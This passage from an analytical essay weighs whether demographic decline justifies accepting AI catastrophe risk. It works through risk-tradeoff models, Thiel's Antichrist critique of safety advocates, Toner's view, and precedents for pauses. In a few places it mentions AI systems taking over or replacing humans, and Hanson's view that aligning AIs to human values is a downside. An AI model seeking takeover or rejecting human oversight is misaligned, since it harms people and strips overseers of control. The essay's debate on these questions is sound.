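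People also want children for their own sake, and many have fewer than they would like. In growth models, a child matters as a future worker and a possible inventor, and a machine can fill both roles. But a machine is no substitute to a couple who wanted a second child or a woman who hoped for grandchildren. Nor does it satisfy anyone who thinks, as Spears and Geruso do, that it is a loss if people who would have had good lives never exist.

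AI might raise births by making parents richer and giving them more free time, or it might as easily lower them by giving young people even better company on a screen. In Kremer's model, rising income brought family size down. If that relationship still holds, an AI boom could keep ideas growing while making births fall faster.

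## How much AI risk to accept if the alternative is decline

If AI could do the work of missing researchers, someone who expects civilisation to decline has a reason to want it soon, even if it is dangerous. The argument runs like this:

1. Without advanced AI, civilisation will stagnate or decline.
2. Advanced AI, if it goes well, would prevent that.
3. So people should accept a higher risk of catastrophe from AI than they would if they could expect a good future without it.

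Thiel prefers AI risk to zero growth. But how much extra risk the prospect of decline justifies depends on whether the alternative to building AI now is never building it or building it later. Decline matters a good deal if AI would otherwise never be built, but hardly at all if it would be built a few years later.

### Now or never

Let V be the value of the future if AI goes well, W the value of the future without AI, and *p* the probability of a catastrophe that leaves nothing. Building AI is better than never building it if (1 − p)V is greater than W, or

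p < 1 − W/V.

If the future without AI would be half as good as the future with it, any risk below 50 per cent is acceptable. If decline makes the future without AI only a quarter as good, the limit rises to 75 per cent. So the third step follows from the first two. The first step is doubtful, because the evidence points more to slower growth than to collapse, and even in Jones's Empty Planet people end up richer than today.

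In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) quantifies the trade-off between growth and extinction. He finds that how much risk to accept depends heavily on risk aversion, represented by γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, well-being can't rise above a certain level, however much income grows.

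In the first model, each year of using AI raises income by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person. That multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money benefits them less. They should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches 10, the ratio of the 10 per cent growth to the 1 per cent risk.

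With γ = 1, this takes 40 years, income rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, it takes four and a half years, income rises by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is only 5, and people should never switch the AI on under either value of γ. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", so the main finding is how much the results depend on the assumptions.

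Jones's second model treats the risk as a single gamble at launch and calculates the highest risk worth taking. He assumes that income would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI and 10 per cent with it. The middle column of the table applies his formula to a world in which income would not grow without AI.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Highest acceptable risk if income would grow 2% a year without AI | If income would not grow without AI | If income would grow 2% without AI, and AI doubles life expectancy |
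|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 44% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 12% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 7.0% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, stagnation therefore more than doubles the acceptable risk. Medical progress that lengthens lives would raise it much more than stagnation or the promise of growth does. This is because people weigh a risk of death directly against extra years of life, while each addition to their income is worth less to them than the last. If AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, stagnation would raise the acceptable risk only from 29 to 34 per cent.

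A shrinking population by itself has little effect on how much AI risk is acceptable. Jones notes that in his first model, steady population decline works like a higher discount rate. In his second, if the population shrank by 1 per cent a year with or without AI, the limit on acceptable risk for γ = 2 would rise only from 4.9 to about 5.5 per cent. If AI also stopped the shrinking, the limit would be about 38 per cent, but only under the large assumption that the happiness of people who would otherwise never be born counts.

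Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable level of AI risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero because extinction would destroy so much future value. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that if people discount the future, a path that ends in certain extinction can rank above the alternatives, provided that the gains arrive soon enough. They recommend more caution in a revised abstract, which says that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety.

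Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of delay. He writes that if safety work can lower the risk, it may be best to wait and use calculations like his only once the risk can't fall any further. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) allows for safety progress during a pause. Houlden later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

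### Now or later

Few people want to rule out advanced AI for ever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want a worldwide ban with no end date. Yet even they seem to favour building it eventually, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

Suppose a company that launches an AI today runs a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each year of waiting reduces the future's value by 1 per cent. After five years, 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, of that value is left. Launching today gives an 80 per cent chance of keeping the full value. To match that, a launch in five years needs a 0.80/0.951, or 84.1 per cent, chance of success. So waiting five years is better if it lowers the risk from 20 per cent to below 15.9 per cent, a cut of about 4 percentage points.

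In general, if the present risk is *p* and a year's delay costs a share *c*, the risk has to fall by

(1 − p) × (1/(1 − c)⁵ − 1).

If delay causes a loss of 2 per cent a year, waiting five years is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about 8.5 percentage points. If the loss is above about 4.4 per cent a year, waiting five years would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely. The required cut is smaller when the present risk is larger, because delay causes a loss only if AI would have gone well. With a present risk of 50 per cent and a loss of 1 per cent a year, a cut of 2.6 points would be enough.

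Nobody knows how much a five-year delay would reduce the risk from AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that another year of research might lower it by about 1 per cent. If that means one percentage point, a five-year delay would be just worthwhile on the lower estimate of its harm, but not on the higher one. The result is close enough to depend on the size of that harm, so it matters how much of the harm comes from decline.

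Population decline would lower income very little over five years. The world's population is still rising, but if it began to fall by 1 per cent a year tomorrow, income after five years would be only about 0.1 per cent lower than with a constant population, in a model like Jones's with productivity growth starting at 1 per cent. The large losses come after several generations, and an AI launched in 2035 instead of 2030 would arrive long before them.

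Hanson makes a more alarming forecast in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, where he estimates that the world has a bit over half a century's worth of progress left at past rates. He expects a gradual slowdown as the population falls, which leaves time for a five-year delay, and he thinks innovation would stop for a few centuries, not for ever. There would be a strong reason to hurry if a collapse were equally likely in every year, with an average wait of 55 years, because each year of delay would then carry a risk of collapse of nearly 2 per cent.

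The best reply is that a five-year delay may last fifty years, because a government that postpones AI once can do it again for the same reasons. Over fifty years, the losses from a shrinking population do mount up. The argument from decline is therefore a good objection to an open-ended ban but a poor one to a delay that ends on a fixed date or when developers meet a definite safety standard.

### Bostrom's two answers

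Bostrom has argued for both patience and haste. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argues that every second of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives, but that anyone who counts all those lives equally should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. If the future could last a billion years, lowering that risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, which is 1 per cent of the total. A year's delay would lose only about a ten-millionth of 1 per cent of the future's value. On this view, decline would matter only if it threatened to keep humanity out of space permanently.

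His 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he expects that superintelligence could cure ageing. The average person has about 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now lengthens the average life when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have dangerous surgery.

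The 97 per cent is the answer to the now-or-never question. Bostrom also works out what happens if safety improves over time. Let *m₀* be today's annual death rate (1/40), *m₁* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the remaining risk falls. His formula implies that people should launch as soon as the risk is down to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The table applies the formula to different rates of safety progress.

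| Share of the remaining risk that each year removes | Highest risk worth taking today | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The limit falls from 97 to 19 per cent if each year of waiting removes just a tenth of the remaining risk. The 97 per cent figure assumes a choice between now and never, so it can't be used to argue against a short delay. The optimal wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because rapid progress soon removes most of the risk and very slow progress isn't worth waiting for. Discounting later years of life also lowers the limit. At 3 per cent a year, the rate Bostrom uses in several versions, the now-or-never limit drops from 97 to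 44 per cent, assuming that life after AI is longer but no better.

His case for speed hardly depends on decline. If living conditions without AI were to halve in quality, the highest AI risk worth accepting in a now-or-never choice would rise only from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent. Delay is harmful in his model because people grow old and die, which also happens in thriving civilisations. He accepts that it could make sense to wait decades longer if effective anti-ageing treatment were on its way without superintelligence. Low birth rates matter indirectly, because they raise the average age and so the share of people with little time left to wait, but that change also takes decades.

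Bostrom thinks researchers will make the fastest progress on safety once they have the finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to build it quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He recognises that companies might not stop at that point. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as development moving to less careful countries, or better hardware accumulating and making the next advance more sudden. In such cases waiting could raise the risk, and launching at once would be better under the delay calculation.

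The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush, a position he finds abhorrent. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expects people to quote its surgery comparison and ignore its assumptions. Bostrom states those assumptions clearly. In a preface to the online version, he writes that he set aside the interests of future generations to keep the text short and might never return to them.

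That omission makes a big difference to how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. On his figures, waiting five years has to cut a 20 per cent risk by about 10 points, because roughly 2.5 per cent of the people who could benefit die each year. If living people's extra years make up only a tenth of what is at stake and a very long future makes up the rest, the loss from waiting falls to about 0.25 per cent a year, and a cut of one point is enough. Few people care only about those now alive or care as much about a stranger in a million years as about their own family, so most will want an answer somewhere between those in his two papers.

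### Stagnation as exposure to danger

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a long stagnation could be dangerous because it could trap humanity at a level of technology where it can make terrible weapons, such as engineered diseases, but cannot yet defend itself against them. He compares this to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. If such dangers carried a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance over 300 years of stagnation would be about 26 per cent.

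Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, prove that faster progress lowers the total risk of catastrophe if the annual risk depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is then the sum, over all levels, of the annual risk at each level multiplied by the years the world spends there, and faster progress shortens the time spent at every level. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year and lasts a century, the chance of catastrophe during it is 18 per cent. Getting through it in half the time lowers that to 9.5 per cent, whereas staying in it for ever makes catastrophe certain.

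Progress helps in this model only if some later stage is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that there is reason to expect one because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. They expect risk to rise and then fall with wealth, as some kinds of pollution do. In an earlier version of the work, Aschenbrenner warned that even a short stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. He wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

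This insight leaves most of the case for a technological pause intact, contrary to 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), because a five-year pause isn't permanent stagnation. At a background risk of 0.2 per cent a year, waiting five years adds about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If launching AI now would carry a 20 per cent risk, a pause that lowered it by one percentage point would more than make up for the risk added by waiting.

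Their result also applies to progress in all fields at once, and they acknowledge that speeding up AI alone can be dangerous. In one of their examples, safety measures improve over time regardless of technological progress, so speeding up the technology can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. They also discuss risks that come from developing a technology rather than living with it. If each invention carries a one-time risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, faster development brings that risk forward without reducing it. Launching a superintelligence looks more like this than like a dangerous stage to pass through quickly, and if the launch would become safer with time, hurrying increases the risk.

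A commenter on *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* adds that if risk is low today and a very high peak lies ahead, stagnation might be better than growing toward that peak. The newest version of the theory is more moderate than the first. In it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) look for the growth rate that minimises total risk, which means growth can be too fast as well as too slow. They find that this rate is usually positive and may easily be high.

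Dangers other than AI limit how long it makes sense to delay launching AGI. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these dangers against the risk of launching and is surprised by how easily a few per cent of AI risk could be a rational gamble. If each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk and other dangers carry a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, then once the AI risk falls below about 2 per cent, another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes.

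But the size of the background risk is uncertain. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the steady risk from sources such as asteroids at only 0.003 per cent a year, low enough to justify waiting a thousand years. It treats other new inventions as a greater concern, because their combined risk could be as high as AI's. If AI could protect people from those inventions, developing it first might lower the total risk. This is a better reason for haste than falling birth rates, and it would apply equally if every couple had three children. A stagnating world would also develop those inventions more slowly.

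### Rescue or replacement

Hanson thinks AI could cure cultural drift, the build-up of harmful values that selection no longer removes. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, he observes that most people don't want capitalism to control much more of human life, but seem to mind less if it controls AIs. Firms that ran AIs with unproductive habits would lose money to firms whose AIs had better ones, so selection would resume.

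In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he explains why selection would be strong. Owners could copy digital minds faster than the economy grows, so wages would soon fall to the minimum that keeps a mind running. Groups with bad customs could then die out from poverty or war, as peasant communities once did. He is less sure about the other conditions for healthy evolution. Cheap communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, though different groups might handle the transition differently. He also sees no reason for their values to drift less than people's do.

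Hanson's version of the argument works only if people neither love AIs too much nor fear them too much. People who loved AIs too much would give them rights that protect them from the market, while people who feared them too much would tie them to human values, making the AIs share in humanity's drift. Hanson considers this a neglected downside of AI safety efforts. His argument therefore conflicts with the usual one, in which AI rescues a declining society by reliably doing what people want.

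A reader of the post asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether. Under selection for profit, people would be kept around only as long as they were useful or the law protected them. Hanson wants to save the parts of today's culture that people cherish, but minds living at subsistence, in an economy that he guesses might double every few months, seem unlikely to preserve liberty or open inquiry better than the Amish would.

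Hanson replies that distant descendants will have strange values anyway. He thinks people should let digital minds change about as much as humans would have changed without them, even if the change happens much sooner. Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview with him, describes his view of AIs as humanity's descendants. The argument has some merit, since nobody alive in 1700 would have approved of everything in the present. But their great-great-grandchildren did not push them aside. If centuries of change happen within a few years, people now alive will experience it and may not survive it.

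Someone who cares mainly that intelligence continues in some form could still count the replacement of people by machines as a success. It would be a disaster for a couple who hoped for grandchildren, or for a patient waiting for one of Bostrom's cures. Anyone who uses Hanson's hope to justify taking more risk should say whether they count a world of thriving machines and no people toward V, the value of success, or toward *p*, the probability of disaster.

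## The claim that AI safety advocates want stasis

Many critics of AI safety advocates think the two sides want different futures, and don't just disagree about how long to delay AI. They suspect that the advocates dislike an uncontrolled future in itself and would want restrictions even if the risk were small. The vocabulary for this charge comes from a book about American politics in the 1990s.

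### Postrel's contrast

In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel, then editor of the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the divide between left and right no longer explained many political disputes. On trade, free-traders faced both conservatives who feared for national sovereignty and leftists who feared for social justice. She proposed sorting people by how they felt about an open-ended future. Dynamists welcome "constant creation, discovery, and competition", while stasists value stability and control. Some stasists, whom she called reactionaries, want to keep or restore an older way of life. Others, whom she called technocrats, like progress as long as someone directs it. Critics who say AI safety advocates want stasis mostly have technocrats in mind.

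Dynamists still need rules. Toner (2025), in *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, lists the five things that Postrel thinks good rules do:

1. They let individuals and groups act on what they themselves know.
2. They apply to simple, general units that people can combine in many ways. Contract law, for example, does not list the permitted kinds of business.
3. They allow commitments that others can understand, rely on and enforce.
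4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback.
5. They provide a framework within which people can set up more detailed rules of their own, which compete with one another.

A rule can therefore be strict without being stasist. A law against poisoning a river lets factories find their own way to comply, while a law that prescribes one type of filter for every factory stops anyone from using a better one.

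### Andreessen and effective accelerationism

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He names Postrel and Julian Simon among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism and thinks the Earth could easily hold 50 billion people. His list of enemies includes stagnation, the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and "existential risk", though he says these enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He argues that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths, and that preventing an AI that would have saved someone is a form of murder.

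Delay probably would cost lives, and Bostrom's case for haste also starts from those deaths. But if failing to launch a life-saving system is murder, launching a lethal one must be too, so the argument needs an estimate of the danger. Andreessen had given his estimate four months earlier, when he called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error. If he is right about that, precautions against it achieve nothing, and it is natural to suspect that people who insist on them want control for its own sake. His charge of stasis follows mostly from his view of the risk and gives no reason to share that view.

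Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He argues that the universe favours systems that capture and use up energy, that intelligent life and markets are very good at this, and that people should help the process along. The founders said that they had no particular loyalty to biological life. This goes well beyond Andreessen, who promises that technology will serve people. The physics also doesn't imply that people should help, since a forest fire uses up energy quickly and nobody feels obliged to spread one.

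### Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel's version is stranger and more elaborate. In 2011 he complained that technology had stalled. He now argues that fear of catastrophe could lead to a world government that would make the stall permanent. He calls that government, or whoever leads it, the Antichrist, the false saviour whom Christians have traditionally expected to rule the world before it ends. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, he named Nero and Napoleon as possible forerunners.

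In a June 2025 interview for The New York Times, he explained the idea to Douthat, the author of *The Decadent Society*. He said that a would-be world ruler in the seventeenth century might have been a mad scientist, but that today it is far more likely to be someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Douthat objected that Thunberg was on a boat in the Mediterranean protesting against Israel, as The Nation (2025) reports.

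That autumn Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires" because he thought they argue for a world government that would do this. He took the slogan "peace and safety" from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, and the Greek word *katechon*, for the force that holds the Antichrist back, from the second. He thought the United States was the natural candidate for both Antichrist and *katechon*, since it leads the resistance to a world state but also runs many of the systems that such a state would need, such as sanctions and the tracking of bank payments. He declined to offer a formula for resisting and told his listeners to think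 for themselves.

In March 2026 Thiel took his Antichrist lectures to Rome, where politicians called his ideas scandalous. Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, reports that a Catholic institute and an Italian cultural association with far-right ties helped organise them. According to the Jesuit writer Spadaro (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Rome*, Thiel thought a world war unlikely and a just peace possible, but he thought the most probable outcome was an "unjust peace", in which people give up their freedom for security.

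Thiel also wrote two essays with Sam Wolfe for First Things, an American religious magazine. One of them, *Voyages to the End of the World*, follows the Antichrist through four works of fiction, from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* to the Japanese comic *One Piece*. Its argument depends on the last two. In Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien invasion, killing millions, to frighten America and the Soviet Union into forming a world government before they destroy each other. *One Piece* is set eight centuries into the rule of such a government, which has suppressed old technology and forbidden the study of its own origins. Thiel and Wolfe think *Watchmen* shows why people would accept a world government and *One Piece* shows what life under it would be like. They recast the 1946 slogan "One world or none?" as a choice between Antichrist and Armageddon, and say a Christian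 should answer "Neither".

The second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, appeared in First Things in July 2026. Thiel and Wolfe claim that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and said so openly only after he resigned. They suggest that he saw something of the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who sought world peace through a shared global ethic. The essay mentions AI once, in a list of things that young people fear, and does not discuss regulating it. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the essay as an attack on people who regulate technology and the climate, which describes the lectures better.

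Thiel has been blunter in person. At a festival in Aspen that summer, he said Pope Leo XIV was in effect working for the Chinese communists by calling for strict AI regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Pope Serving as 'Chinese Communist Agent' by Criticizing AI*, which relays a CNN report.

### What the argument needs

Without the theology, Thiel's reasoning has five premises.

1. When wealth stops growing, people fight over what there is, and societies become autocratic.
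2. Technology has stalled almost everywhere except computing, so AI is the main hope of growth.
3. People who fear catastrophe will accept a world government that promises to keep them safe.
4. That government would stop science, and nobody could escape from it.
5. People who warn about AI spread the fear and ask for global controls.

He concludes that they are helping to build a tyranny, whether or not they mean to.

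The second premise fits badly with Thiel's own opinion of AI. He told Douthat that AI was more than a "nothing burger" but less than a total transformation, roughly comparable to the internet in the late 1990s, and that it might not be enough to end the stagnation. If so, slowing it down would be unfortunate but could hardly condemn the world to zero growth, and managing it would not require a world government. Some AI safety advocates want global controls because they expect AI to be far more powerful than that. If Thiel agreed with them about its power, he would have more to lose from a slowdown but also more reason to fear the technology.

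The third premise has had one good historical test. After 1945 people had every reason to fear Armageddon, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, agreed that lasting peace required world government, but none was formed. Thiel and Wolfe treat John F. Kennedy's speech at American University in June 1963 as a revival of the "one world" project. Within two months, the speech was followed by a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left the testing powers as sovereign as before. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons created a lasting inequality between countries with the bomb and countries without it, and it gave international inspectors more to do. Even so, eighty years of nuclear fear have not produced a state that could stop all science.

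Thiel answers that world regulation already exists in practice, because other countries defer to American agencies on drugs and reactors. He told Douthat that nobody could design a small modular reactor and simply build it in Argentina. But Argentina began building a small reactor of its own design in 2014, under its own regulator, and the project stalled mainly for lack of money. Russia and China already operate small reactors. Thiel's remark about the Pope also weakens his case, because if China would race ahead while the West hesitated, the world government he fears must be a long way off.

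The fifth premise is partly true. Yudkowsky wants an international authority with power over AI, but he doesn't want to stop all science. He and Soares hope that researchers will find ways to make people more intelligent. Bostrom fits Thiel's description even less well, since his 2026 paper struck Häggström as a case for rushing ahead. However, an earlier paper of Bostrom's fits the description much better, and Toner dislikes that paper too.

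### Priests and sceptics

Theologians object first to Thiel's use of the Bible. In the passage about peace and safety, Paul warns that destruction will surprise people who think they are safe, and he does not mention the Antichrist. On that reading, the danger is complacency, and someone who warns of a coming disaster has more in common with Paul than with the people he criticises. Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, calls the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon a false dilemma because in scripture the Antichrist brings Armageddon about and perishes in it. He also asks why entrepreneurs with enormous power over other people's data should count as a restraint on tyranny.

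The evidence about Benedict offers little support for Thiel's politics. The retired pope wrote in 2015 that the power of the Antichrist was expanding. When he returned to the subject in a 2018 interview, his complaint was about secular morals, not safety rules. He described a society that shuns people for opposing its "anti-Christian creed".

Spadaro is more sympathetic. He agrees that a promise of peace can hide injustice and that technology could become an instrument of total control, but he objects that Thiel's remedies would make the danger worse. Rivalry between states makes shared risks harder to manage, and Palantir, the company Thiel co-founded, helps to build the kind of surveillance systems that a tyranny would need.

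Spadaro also thinks Thiel has misused René Girard, the French thinker who most influenced Thiel. Girard taught that people copy one another's desires, that this leads to conflict, and that crowds find peace by turning on a scapegoat. He believed Christianity exposed the scapegoat's innocence. Naming three individuals as soldiers of the Antichrist comes uncomfortably close to the scapegoating Girard warned against. Girard's theory also raises a problem for the first premise. If people want things because their neighbours have them, growth can supply more cars and houses, but it can't give everyone higher status than the people next door.

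Secular critics point out that the theory suits Thiel's investments. *L’Antéchrist, c’est les autres*, in the French magazine Causeur, says that it serves his business admirably. His interests may explain why the theory attracts him, but they don't make it false, and AI safety advocates at AI companies have interests too. Thiel's friend Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, appeals instead to Thiel's record, including the first outside investment in Facebook, but that record is weak evidence about how likely a world state is. Lichtenberg's other objection is more serious. If people who regulate AI serve the Antichrist, no one can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation is good.

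### Toner's verdict

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, thinks critics are wrong to call AI safety advocates anti-technology or afraid of all risk. The advocates she knows are early adopters who admire the industrial revolution, and many like long-shot bets with a large expected payoff. But she thinks some of their policies are stasist in Postrel's sense, and that the community as a whole can seem stasist too. This is an insider's judgement rather than a survey finding, but she has no obvious motive to exaggerate the fault.

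In 2023 many AI safety advocates wanted governments to license the training of the most advanced models. That August, Toner helped run two workshops on how licensing might work. The conclusion was that it wasn't feasible, at least at the time. Toner also criticises the policy of keeping dangerous AI in few hands, known as nonproliferation, and the old assumption that it would be best to have few leading AI projects, perhaps only one.

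*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper that Bostrom co-wrote, supports that assumption with a model of a race in which each team can gain speed by skimping on safety. With more teams, each has to skimp more to have a chance of winning, so the winner is likely to be more careless. A single team would avoid the race, but it would have no one to check it, and if it succeeded it might have more power than any government in history. Thiel has similarly told an audience that a future in which only the next large language models mattered would be uncomfortably centralised.

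Toner's clearest example is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could have built at home from glass, metal and a battery. According to the hypothesis, continued progress will eventually produce such an invention, and civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it becomes much better at policing individuals and governing the world. Protection against every kind of black ball would require constant surveillance of everyone. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, and it isn't clear how far he was recommending the remedy.

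Toner replies that if there are black balls, humanity is probably doomed anyway. Toner also argues that people who worry about them pay too little attention to how bad the remedies would be if there are none, and that many dangerous inventions are probably dark grey, meaning the harm they do depends on how society handles them.

A rough calculation supports her second reply. Suppose some invention has a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, and total surveillance would halve that chance. Surveillance then raises the chance of survival from 90 to 95 per cent, which is worthwhile only if living under it makes the future less than about 5 per cent worse (1 − 0.90/0.95). A 6 per cent chance that the system turned into a permanent, worthless tyranny would cancel the benefit. If the chance of destruction were 50 per cent, however, surveillance would break even even if it made the future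 a third worse. So the case for control depends on how likely the disaster is, as it did for Andreessen.

Toner doesn't simply side with the dynamists, because trial and error also requires people who can learn from the errors, and AI could itself end a dynamic future. A few people might use it to seize and keep power, AI systems might take over, or humans might gradually hand over so many decisions that they lose control. She adds that people have to take part in a dynamic future, a condition she thinks Postrel would accept. An economy of machines that invent and compete while humans are dead or powerless would not count. Verdon's followers might be content with that economy, so they and Postrel's admirers are allies only as long as machines still need people.

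### What safety advocates ask for

The charge of stasis fits some demands much better than others. Many AI safety advocates want published safety tests, protection for employees who report dangers, and outside audits of companies' claims. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called in an open letter for all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose the pause if laboratories refused. No such pause took place. In October 2025, the group published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest, suggesting that nobody should own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring by an international authority.

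| Demand | How long it would last | What it would restrict | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and protection for whistleblowers | Permanently | Secrecy about risks | National law, with the public and rival companies as judges |
| Outside audits | Permanently | Safety claims that nobody has checked | Auditors independent of the company |
| Licences for advanced training | Permanently | Training without approval | A national agency |
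| The 2023 letter | At least six months | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Companies, or governments if they refused |
| The 2025 statement | Until both conditions hold | Superintelligence | Not specified |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | No end date | Most large-scale AI computing | An international authority |

A rule's duration is a poor guide to whether it is stasist. Transparency rules would be permanent, but Toner thinks they fit Postrel's principles well because they give people information to act on and help critics. She says much the same of audits, which make commitments credible. A licence is harder to defend on those principles because newcomers must persuade an official before they can try anything. A pause is a blunt rule that applies to everyone, but it doesn't put anyone in charge of choosing which ideas may go ahead.

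The ban proposed in the 2025 statement is narrow, and a company could still sell medical software or chatbots under it. Its weakness is that it would last until there is scientific consensus. Scientists rarely agree completely on anything contested, and the statement doesn't specify who would decide that they had agreed enough. Those who want to lift the ban would therefore have to keep making their case, perhaps forever, whereas if it lapsed on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it, its supporters would have to make theirs again.

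Only the last of these demands closely resembles what Thiel describes, and even that one concerns a single technology. It is inaccurate to call AI safety advocates stasists as a group, because people can want limits on a technology without opposing it.

### Could a temporary halt become permanent?

Critics who distrust pauses often point to nuclear power, and their best case is Germany. In March 2011, days after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months while it reviewed their safety. None restarted. Parliament voted that summer to abandon nuclear power, and the last German reactors closed in April 2023.

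The American case is less clear. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and utilities later opened around fifty reactors that were already under construction. But they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the accident, so the industry's trouble began at least five years before the pause. Demand for electricity had slowed, interest rates had risen, and building costs had soared, partly because safety rules kept changing. Permanent rules may therefore have done more harm than the pause. Critics of AI regulation could reasonably worry more about slowly accumulating requirements than about a six-month moratorium.

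Some halts to research and technology have been temporary. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met the following February at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions graded by risk. Regulators relaxed many of those rules as evidence of safety accumulated. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it resumed funding with a new review process. Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident and set conditions for reopening them. By the end of 2025 it had restarted 14 of the 33 that could still run.

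The biologists had an obvious reason to resume, because they wanted to do the experiments and had no substitute for them. German voters could burn coal and gas instead, and many had wanted to abandon nuclear power for decades. AI looks more like the biology, because companies and armies want it badly and have no good substitute. A pause would therefore probably be harder to maintain than to end.

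The comparison with nuclear power does not hold for a worldwide halt to AI development. Germany gave up nuclear power while France kept it, so anyone could compare their electricity prices and emissions, and a future German government could buy reactors from abroad. If every country stopped developing AI at once, no rival would gain from carrying on, and no country would show the others what they were missing. A global halt is effective because no one escapes it, but this also removes the pressure to end it. This is the critics' most persuasive argument. It gives good reason to insist on an expiry date, and some reason to prefer agreements that countries can leave.

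### Defensive acceleration

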